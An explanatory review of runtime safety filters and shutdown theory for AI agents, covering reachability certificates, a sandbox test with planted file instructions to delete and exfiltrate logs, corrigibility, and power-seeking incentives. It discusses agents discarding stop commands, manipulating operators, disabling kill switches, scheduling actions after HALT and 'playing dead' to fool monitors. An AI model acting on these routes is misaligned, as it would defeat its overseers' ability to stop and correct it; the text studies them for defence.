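Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, let engineers define the state by hand as a few yes-or-no facts, called *predicates*. Their file-system sandbox has four: whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it can write there, whether it has confirmation for the change, and whether it has already issued a destructive command. These give 16 combinations, few enough for exact calculation.

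The method rests on four assumptions:

- Once the predicates and the next action are known, the rest of the transcript makes no difference to what happens next. This is the *Markov assumption*.
- Harm is permanent.
- An action called HALT is available in every state where no harm has occurred yet, and it always leads to a safe end.
- The environment responds to a command in the same way whichever model issued it.

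The engineers must also list every result that each action might have in each state, though they don't need to know the probabilities.

The filter is a list of permitted actions for each state. Let Vₖ(s) be the highest probability of harm within k more actions that any agent restricted to this list could cause. It is 1 if harm has already occurred and 0 after HALT. For every other state,

Vₖ(s) = max over permitted a of the average of Vₖ₋₁(next state),

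where the average weights each next state by its probability. The maximum treats the agent as an opponent who always picks the permitted action most likely to end in harm. The result therefore holds for every agent behind the filter, however it chooses.

The probabilities come from logs of earlier runs. For each combination of state and action, Baheri and Wei count how often each result occurred and allow for the estimate being wrong. The estimated probabilities may differ from the true ones by a total of

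β = √((2/n) ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ)),

where n is the number of observations, k is now the number of possible results, R is the number of combinations with uncertain results and δ is the accepted chance that any of these estimates is off by more than its β. With 4,000 observations, two possible results, 100 combinations and δ = 5%, β is about 0.064. A result that occurred in 10% of the observations could then have a true probability of up to 13.2%. The calculation uses the worst probabilities within this range.

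Baheri and Wei fix n before looking at the logs, because the number of times an agent tries something can depend on how earlier attempts turned out. If the logs contain too few observations of an action, the calculation uses the worst result on the engineers' list. The filter can therefore block a dangerous action that nobody has tried.

A program builds the filter by starting with every action permitted and removing one at a time until the certified risk is below a chosen limit. Baheri and Wei repeated this with 100 independent sets of 12,000 logged runs on a small grid where they knew the true probabilities. The true risk never exceeded the certified risk. The certified risk averaged 7.4%, and the true worst-case risk averaged 0.8%.

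### Seven agents in a sandbox

In the sandbox, the agent's task was to make an authorized change to a production system. It could do harm by giving itself write access before it had confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending a message. Baheri and Wei built their filter from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never did either. A simpler filter, which treated the logged frequencies as exact, certified a risk of zero, but an adversarial agent behind it always caused harm. Baheri and Wei's filter prevented this by forbidding 4.2% of state-action pairs.

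The same filter was then tested, unchanged, with seven agents. One was the scripted agent, and the other six were three small Qwen2.5 language models, each run at two randomness settings. Each agent ran 150 episodes. In 39 of each agent's episodes, the first file it read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the filter, between zero and 84.7% of an agent's episodes ended in harm. With the filter, none of the 1,050 episodes did.

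If the filter blocked a command, the language model could propose another, but a fourth refusal in a row led to HALT. With its randomness set to zero, the middle-sized model tried to give itself write access before asking for confirmation. After a refusal, it often obtained the confirmation, which raised its success rate from 3.3% to 38.7%. The smallest model, on the same setting, always ended with HALT without completing the task.

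These changes in behavior illustrate a problem that Ray describes in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026). Blocking an action changes what an agent proposes next, so error rates measured without blocking may not apply once the filter is in place. Baheri and Wei's certificate avoids the problem because it covers every way of choosing among the permitted actions.

The certificate requires the predicates to be correct. Ray distinguishes facts that a program can check exactly, such as the total an agent has transferred today, from judgments, such as whether an email contains personal data. If a classifier supplies a predicate, its mistakes add risk.

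### Removing one predicate

Baheri and Wei also tested the Markov assumption by checking, for each combination of state and action with enough data, whether the next state still depended on the state before the current one. With all four predicates, none of the 15 testable combinations showed this dependence. When they removed the predicate for confirmation, four of the seven testable combinations did.

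Without that predicate, an agent that has confirmation and one that does not can be in the same modelled state. Earlier states help to predict what happens next because they hint at which agent it is. More seriously, a filter with only these predicates has to treat both agents alike, although the same command is safe from one and dangerous from the other.

The test can show that a set of predicates is inadequate but not that it is adequate, because it covers only actions that appear in the logs and looks only one state further back. Baheri and Wei can also allow for some dependence on history. If the history can change the probabilities of the next state by a total of at most η, the certified risk over T actions rises by at most Tη/2. For ten actions and η = 0.02, this adds up to ten percentage points, so even a small dependence on history can use up most of a risk budget.

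### What the HALT assumption settles in advance

The HALT assumption makes every harm-free state abortable in one step, so the abortable set is all of K. Baheri and Wei prove that a filter that permits only HALT always meets the risk limit. Both this result and Marín and Chaudhary's kill-switch theorem hold because the model defines stopping as safe. The certificate therefore limits the risk that the agent does something irreversible before it stops, but it does not test whether stopping is itself harmful.

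Assuming that stopping is safe is reasonable in the sandbox, because only further commands can do harm. It would be wrong for the data migration when the only copy of some records is in the program's memory. The certificate also covers a limited number of actions, ten in the sandbox, after which the episode ends, so ending it there has to be safe too.

Ray's theory has a similar limit. Its rules concern only the actions an agent takes, so blocking an action never breaks a rule. A gate that only allows or blocks calls can enforce a cap on transfers, but it cannot enforce a rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. Once it allows a payment, it cannot make the agent confirm, and blocking the payment would also obstruct agents that would have confirmed. A migration that deletes records before writing them does harm in the same way if it stops before the write.

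Real software may not even provide a reliable HALT. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks and found cases in every one where an action took effect after the framework had reported that the run was cancelled. For example, an operator could see a message that the agent had stopped and then find that it had sent an email after that.

Baheri and Wei's calculation could be done without assuming that HALT is always safe. HALT would be treated like any other action, and its possible results would include lost records or a late email. A filter that permits only HALT would then no longer automatically count as safe. In some states, the filter would have to forbid HALT until the agent or a backup program had finished the dangerous step.

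### Choosing actions that keep a safe finish possible

*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to vision-language-action models, which control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. The method leaves the model unchanged and affects only which of its proposed actions is chosen. The paper calls an action a *safe dead end* if it breaks no rule now but leaves the model no chance of finishing the task safely.

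A dead end differs from a doomed state in two ways. First, it is relative to a particular model, and a better model might still find a way out. Second, it depends on whether the model can finish the task, not only on whether it can avoid failure. A robot that can safely put down a cup and switch itself off, but cannot complete its task, is in a dead end even though its state is abortable.

In the simplest version of their theory, the ideal method multiplies the model's probability for each action by the chance that the model then finishes safely. Nguyen and colleagues give an example with four actions:

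| Action | Model's probability | Chance of finishing safely | Probability after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shortcut | 16/27 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe dead end | 8/27 | 0 | 0 |
| Difficult route | 2/27 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Reliable route | 1/27 | 1 | 2/3 |

A filter that only removed unsafe actions would leave the dead end as the most likely choice.

A robot usually can't calculate these chances in time. The practical method, VICS-G, therefore intervenes only at certain moments, such as when the model is about to repeat a movement that has just failed or caused a collision. It then scores up to 13 actions by the probability the model assigns them, their immediate risk and a rough estimate of the chance of finishing. The estimate comes from a fixed formula that favors turning and moving forward and penalizes repetition. If no alternative passes the checks, the robot carries out the model's original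 action, so the method has no fallback that is known to be safe.

Nguyen and colleagues tested VICS-G in simulation on three household tasks, each with two versions of the model. It reduced the average safety cost, a total of penalties for events such as collisions, by between 1.9% and 57.5%. Success rates stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original model's. The largest reduction came in a task where the robot had to find an object:

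| Method | Success | Safety cost | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.0% | 7.97 | 92 |
| Immediate risk only | 67.5% | 0.93 | 71 |
| VICS-G | 75.5% | 3.39 | 92 |

The method that considered only immediate risk had by far the lowest cost, but it finished fewer tasks and its episodes were shorter, which left less time for something to go wrong. The same was true of the guardrail that stopped the simulation.

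It is unclear whether the formula for future chances contributed to the improvement. When Nguyen and colleagues set its weight to zero and kept everything else the same, the differences in cost and violations were small enough to be due to chance in all six settings. In the object-finding task above, success was three points higher without the formula. In another experiment, they replaced one early decision per episode with a comparison of four simulated futures for each candidate action. The number of tasks completed without any safety cost rose from 48 to 52 out of 172, which could also be due to chance.

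### Guarantees, learning and assumptions compared

| | Pandya and colleagues | Baheri and Wei | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | none | limit on the probability of harm during a task, with chosen confidence | none for a whole task |
| Learned part | monitor and fallback, in a simulator | probabilities of results, from logs | none beyond the original model |
| Main assumptions | the simulator reports failures correctly, and the text contains what matters | the predicates are sufficient, the lists of results are complete, and HALT is safe | the robot receives accurate signals about collisions, costs and distances |
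| Response to a rejected action | a recovery action | another proposal, then HALT | another likely action, or the original one |

Only Baheri and Wei provide a guarantee for a whole task, and their guarantee requires the most knowledge from the engineers. Pandya and colleagues need less knowledge about the state but have to train in a simulator, which may not exist for an agent that works in a company's email and databases.

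None of the three sets of experiments let an agent schedule jobs or start other agents. If Baheri and Wei's sandbox had a scheduling tool, an agent could schedule a deletion to run after it chose HALT. To account for this, the model would need a predicate for pending jobs, and it would also have to represent HALT as leading to harm whenever such a job was pending.

A quantity can also be missing because the agent cannot observe it. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this with a robot arm that held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. A learned filter with an ordinary camera and an infrared camera succeeded in all 20 trials, while one with only the ordinary camera failed in 85% of trials. Engineers who know that temperature matters can estimate it and allow for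 errors, but a learned state may omit it, leaving no estimate to which a safety margin could be applied. Training with infrared images helped even when the robot later had only the ordinary camera, though it made the filter more cautious.

Software agents have a similar problem when a command returns an error. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains that an error message does not prove that the command had no effect. If a payment request times out, the money may or may not have left the account. A predicate that becomes true only when the bank confirms the payment would be false in both cases, so the agent might pay twice. The cautious alternative is to keep both possibilities in the state and permit only actions that are safe in either. After the timeout, the agent could ask the bank what had happened, but could not pay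 again until it knew. Pandya and colleagues mention this approach but use a single estimate of the state for simplicity.

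## What the model does not say about shutdown

To stop an agent safely, an operator needs a safe way to stop from the current state and an agent that follows it when told to. If the state is in the abortable set, some control can bring the system to rest without failure, but this does not mean that the agent will use it.

Take the migration agent that writes each batch before deleting it, which an operator could safely kill at any time. Suppose it follows two rules:

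1. If a stop command arrives, discard it.
2. Move the next batch or, if none is left, check the new database for errors again.

This agent never leaves the abortable set, but it also never obeys a stop command. An agent that deletes each batch first and halts as soon as it receives a stop command is obedient, but it may lose records by halting.

### What makes an agent corrigible

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Such an agent at least tolerates attempts to change it or turn it off, and doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it keeps itself correctable even as it modifies itself or creates new agents. They argue that most agents would not behave this way by default, because an agent can usually achieve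 more of its goal by continuing to run.

For an agent with a shutdown button, they list five requirements. The agent's goals should:

1. make it shut down when someone presses the button
2. give it no reason to prevent the press
3. give it no reason to cause the press
4. make it build other agents only if those obey shutdown commands too
5. otherwise leave it to pursue its normal task.

The second and third requirements are hard to meet together. The agent gains by keeping its operators from pressing the button if the reward for shutting down is too low, and by alarming them into pressing it if the reward is too high. *Utility indifference* adjusts the reward so that the agent's expected reward is the same whether or not anyone presses the button.

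Soares and colleagues show with a coin toss how this can go wrong. The agent gets 10 points for heads and none for tails, so it expects 5 points from watching the toss. But it could build a small arm that presses the button after tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, when the agent gets 10 points, so the adjustment would also give it 10 points on average for a press. The agent builds the arm because it then expects 10 points whichever way the coin lands.

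Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a related property, *shutdown instructability*, by what the agent does rather than by its goals. In their model, the agent acts, a person may then request shutdown, and the agent acts again. Let J be the value of the outcome to that person, with zero as a neutral level, and J_off the value if the agent shuts down. The property has three conditions:

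- **Obedience:** P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1. The "do" means that the condition covers requests the person would never actually make.
- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that the person requests shutdown whenever E[J | I] < E[J_off | I], where I is what the person knows.
- **Caution:** E[J_off] ≥ 0, so shutting down does no harm on average.

Together these conditions guarantee that the agent is beneficial on average. When continuing would be worse than shutting down, the person asks the agent to shut down and it obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. So E[J] is at least E[J_off], which is at least zero.

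### Where abortability helps

| Condition | Subject | What abortability contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down on request (both papers) | obedience | a safe way to comply, but no reason to |
| Do not prevent or cause the press (Soares and colleagues) | influence on the overseer | nothing |
| Ensure vigilance (Carey and Everitt) | influence on the overseer | nothing |
| Build only agents that obey (Soares and colleagues) | obedience of other agents | a safe way for them to comply, if the state includes them |
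| Otherwise pursue the task (Soares and colleagues) | usefulness | nothing |
| Caution (Carey and Everitt) | harmless shutdown | much of what is needed, if K covers the harm |

An agent can be obedient and never mislead anyone, yet avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. On the aircraft with every runway closed, no sensible passenger would ask for the autopilot to be switched off. A cautious agent cannot put people in that position, because it stays in the abortable set.

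Unlike abortability, caution is about averages, so an agent can meet it even if shutting down sometimes does serious harm, provided the benefits outweigh the harm. Abortability rules out any failure on the way to rest but doesn't count losses that K leaves out. The agent with 446 cloud servers can abort, but only by spending nearly all of its owner's money. Caution is defined in terms of the owner's true values, whereas an engineer can check abortability without knowing everything the owner values.

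Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) make a similar distinction in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*. They represent shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent cannot leave after entering. Designers can include only harmless shutdowns in this set, so the model can require caution. But the agent may still resist shutdown for a while, or influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it reaches a safe state later.

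Theories of obedience often assume that a safe stop is available. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes giving an agent five goals, weighted so that deferring to people counts for more than the task. In the model, an action called OFF always leads to a permanent shutdown state, whatever the agent was doing. Soares and colleagues also assume that someone has already specified safe shutdown, and call this assumption unrealistic. For example, an agent halfway through constructing a building could drop control of the heavy machinery at once or spend days dismantling what it has built. Once engineers have decided what counts as harm, they can use the rest set and the abortable set to work out which it should do.

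### Making obedience a constraint

Engineers can build some obedience into K. Suppose they add to the cloud agent's state a clock that starts when a stop command arrives. They count it as a failure if any server is still running eight hours later, and they treat the command as a disturbance that may come at any time. The discriminating kernel, the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure whatever the disturbance, then contains only states from which it can shut down every server within eight hours of a command.

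A safety filter for this kernel makes the agent comply with a shutdown command even if it is unwilling, provided that it cannot bypass the filter. With five servers running, the agent can wait three hours after the command before it starts winding down, but then the filter permits only shutting down one server an hour.

The model's guarantee of a safe stop does not cover an agent's influence on its operators, because it applies only after somebody gives the shutdown command. An agent that hides a problem from its operators may never receive that command. To rule this out, the engineers would have to include the operators' beliefs in the model's state and decide which ways of changing them are acceptable.

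Even shutdown instructability allows some manipulation. Carey and Everitt describe an agent that cures cancer while manipulating a person into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person might let it continue because the benefit outweighs the manipulation.

### Why more power makes more states safe

The kernel may also give an agent a reason to seek power. Compare two systems with the same dynamics f and constraint set K. The first has actions U(x) and disturbances W, while the second has actions U′(x) and disturbances W′. Suppose the second controller has at least as many options and faces no additional disturbances, so that U(x) ⊆ U′(x) for every x, and W′ ⊆ W. Then

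Disc(K) ⊆ Disc′(K),

where Disc′(K) is the discriminating kernel of the second system.

To prove this, take any x in Disc(K) and any w in W′. Since w is also in W, some u in U(x) gives f(x, u, w) in Disc(K), and this u is also in U′(x). So Disc(K) also meets the defining condition of a discriminating kernel in the second system. Disc′(K) is the largest subset of K that meets this condition, so it contains Disc(K).

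*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* proves the part about disturbances for continuous time, where a safe set remains safe if the new disturbances stay within the old range on the set's boundary, even if they exceed that range inside the set.

The car that can brake at 5 m/s² but may lose 1 m/s² to a bad road needs up to 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. Improving the brakes to 6 m/s² would reduce this to 40 metres, and so would a road that never reduces braking. Either change would enlarge the kernel, but a better radio would not, because it would not help the car stop.

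Suppose designers reward an agent for every step it spends in the kernel, and recompute the kernel whenever its permissions or surroundings change. The cloud agent with four servers and $90 is doomed, but the same state becomes safe if the agent gains access to its owner's savings.

Stop commands can also be treated as disturbances. For the migration agent that deletes before it writes, the states in which a kill command would lose records are outside the discriminating kernel. If the agent disables the command, those states become part of the kernel. Rewarding the agent for staying in the robust abortable set instead doesn't help, because disabling the command enlarges that set in the same way.

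People are often among the disturbances. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) write in *Human-AI Safety* that engineers designing machines to work around people often plan against a "virtual" human adversary. Bajcsy and Fisac argue that AI systems should likewise keep people safe whatever those people might conceivably do. Mitsch and colleagues proved a rule for ground robots that requires more free space before a robot may accelerate when people can approach than when nothing else moves. A robot that locked people out of a corridor could therefore accelerate in tighter spaces.

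A larger kernel does not benefit every agent, because one that can easily stay in the present kernel already receives the full reward for doing so. An agent gains from a larger kernel if it is outside the present one or likely to leave it, if the reward depends on its safety margin, or if, like most useful agents, it also has a task that it could do faster with more freedom.

### Can the agent change the odds?

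One reply is that the proof compares two separate systems, and an agent can benefit only if its own actions can turn one into the other. A car cannot change the grip of the road, and a delivery robot with no control over doors cannot lock anyone out. This is a good reply for machines with a short list of physical actions, and engineers can check that list.

The model is weaker for an agent that can send messages, request permissions or change access rules. In Bajcsy and Fisac's model, an AI system's outputs change a person's beliefs and intentions, and so what the person does next. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot should specify a microwave-safe bowl, because the child might otherwise use a metal one. This advice keeps the child safe by making a dangerous action less likely. Locking a worker out of a corridor also prevents dangerous actions, and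 the mathematics treats the two alike unless K, the set of allowed states, distinguishes them.

If the agent can change its permissions or its surroundings, a correct model includes them in the state. The agent cannot enlarge the kernel of this larger system, but some states in that kernel are safe only because a door is locked or a kill command is disabled. Unless K excludes such states, the permitted-action map can include actions that lead to them, and sometimes it includes no others. For example, the robot moving at 1 m/s towards an open doorway 1.2 metres away may be unable to stop before someone comes through. If it can close the door remotely, that may be its only permitted action.

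The designers can add constraints to K requiring that the kill command work and that people be free to leave, which helps with the cases they think of. Soares and colleagues warn against relying on penalties for particular kinds of manipulation, because an agent with a reason to manipulate people will look for kinds the penalties do not cover. A list of constraints can have similar gaps.

### Does an external filter avoid the problem?

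The other reply is that a filter outside the agent receives no reward, so it has no incentive to enlarge the viability kernel. If the filter's model is fixed, the agent can't gain by changing the real disturbances either. After the robot locks the corridor, the model still allows for someone approaching, so the filter requires as much free space as before.

This works only if the filter does not depend on anything the agent can influence. The controller that Fujii and Pham designed for robot arms sensibly lets an arm move faster when people are further away, but an agent rewarded for finishing quickly would then gain by keeping people at a distance. A filter that updates its model has the same weakness. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* describes a filter that estimates disturbances from measurements and gives the learning system more freedom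 when the estimate is tighter. An agent that could keep its surroundings unusually calm while the filter collected data would gain freedom that might be unsafe later. Never updating the model avoids this, but the model may then become wrong as conditions change.

The agent behind the filter may also learn to avoid being overruled. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that when a supervisor sometimes replaces an agent's chosen action during training, some learning algorithms ignore the replacements completely, while others learn to avoid those that reduce their reward. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the common algorithms Q-learning and standard SARSA give the agent no reason to prevent replacements, because they assume that its next action will not be replaced. An agent trained with a version of SARSA that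 learns from the actions actually carried out takes later replacements into account and tries to disable the off-switch.

Developers can therefore reduce the problem by choosing a suitable algorithm. But the analysis concerns learning during training, and a language model can also change its plan during a task. In Baheri and Wei's sandbox, a model often asked for confirmation after the filter refused a command. The designers wanted this response, but another model might look for a route the filter does not check.

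An external filter with a fixed model removes the agent's reward for enlarging the kernel, but not its other reasons to avoid restrictions. The designers must therefore also prevent the agent from altering the filter or its inputs.

### Successors and self-modification

Sub-agents may keep running after the main agent stops, so the state in Nayebi's model includes a description of each one. Carey and Everitt count the agent as shut down only if its sub-agents have shut down too. With sub-agents in the state, the rest set contains only states in which all of them can be left as they are.

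Checking that each agent can be stopped safely on its own does not show that all of them can be stopped safely together. For example, two cloud agents might share an account with $100 and run four servers each, with each agent needing $100 to wind down. Either could wind down if the other cost nothing, but together they need $200. Franco and Gershenson (2026) state the general point that agents which are safe alone can be unsafe together in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*.

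An agent may also have no reason to make its successors stoppable. Soares and colleagues imagine one that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site, where making the machinery respond to the shutdown button takes a little extra work. They prove that an agent with utility indifference would not do even the smallest amount of extra work for this, however harmful it would be if the machinery kept going after a shutdown command. Utility indifference adjusts the agent's utility to offset the harm, so only the extra work affects its choice. According to Carey and Everitt, a later method, *causal indifference*, avoids this fault by making the agent prepare for a shutdown command without trying to influence whether it comes. But it gives the agent no reason to keep people properly informed.

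Self-modification raises a similar problem. If an agent can add or remove its own permissions, the state should include them. Otherwise, a certificate for the old system is no longer valid once the permissions change. Losing an action can make a safe state doomed, as when the cloud agent loses permission to shut down servers. Gaining an action cannot shrink the kernel, but the new action may lead out of it, and a filter that uses the old list of actions will not check for that. A sub-agent's commands may also lead out of the kernel unchecked if they bypass the filter.

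Baheri and Wei's certificate covers every model behind the filter, so it would stay valid even if the agent rewrote its own weights. The new model would still have to act only through the filter, and the environment would have to respond to commands as before.

Gunter and colleagues study how far a shutdown guarantee survives small changes in the environment. Suppose that every policy within some distance ε of the best possible reward reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. In a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best reward then reaches a safe state in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, provided that it does not "play dead". An agent plays dead by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but from which it can return. A change that creates such a state can break the guarantee, however small the change is. For example, a monitor that checks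 only whether a process is idle could mistake such a state for shutdown if the agent had scheduled its own restart.

### Verifying a modified agent

Nayebi proves that if the guarantee has to last forever, no algorithm can restore a lapsed certificate for every agent and environment by examining the modified agent. For any computer program P, one can build an agent that runs P, does nothing else while P is running, and misbehaves if P finishes. An algorithm that could always tell whether such an agent would ever misbehave could also tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

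The result does not mean that every agent is unverifiable. An agent that can only turn a lamp on and off, for example, is easy to check. The result also does not rule out filters, because a filter can block every action it cannot show to be safe without predicting what the agent will do. Franco and Gershenson prove that no filter can both block all programs with a given dangerous behavior and allow all others. A filter that relies on an inner approximation works within this limit by blocking some harmless actions too. Franco and Gershenson also point out that a list of approved tools gives little protection if it includes a general-purpose interpreter, since the agent can pass the interpreter a dangerous program as data.

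The question becomes decidable if there are limits on the agent's context, the size of the values it handles and the running time of its tools, as long as the list of dangerous requests is checkable. Answering it can still be impractical. Franco and Gershenson show that a verifier that can only observe the agent's responses may have to test every possible context. If the context holds ten entries and each can take ten values, that means more than ten billion tests.

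Nayebi's solution is to check only the next H steps. If the agent and its environment can make only finitely many random choices in that time, a computer can in principle try them all. Nayebi also states that a randomized algorithm can efficiently tell whether the probability of misbehavior within H steps is exactly zero, but the proof does not establish this. Its algorithm estimates the probability from many simulated runs and classifies the agent as safe if the estimate is below one quarter. With enough runs, an agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would almost always pass.

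The method can be made to work if nothing is random, because the probability of misbehavior is then either zero or one. Otherwise, sampling can support a weaker claim. If 3,000 independent runs show no misbehavior, a tester can be 95% confident that its probability is below 0.1% in runs of the same kind.

A guarantee for H steps normally allows a failure at step H + 1. The exception is a task that always ends in the rest set within H steps. If a verifier can show that no failure occurs before the task ends, and that no sub-agent or scheduled job can cause one afterwards, the finite check guarantees safety forever.
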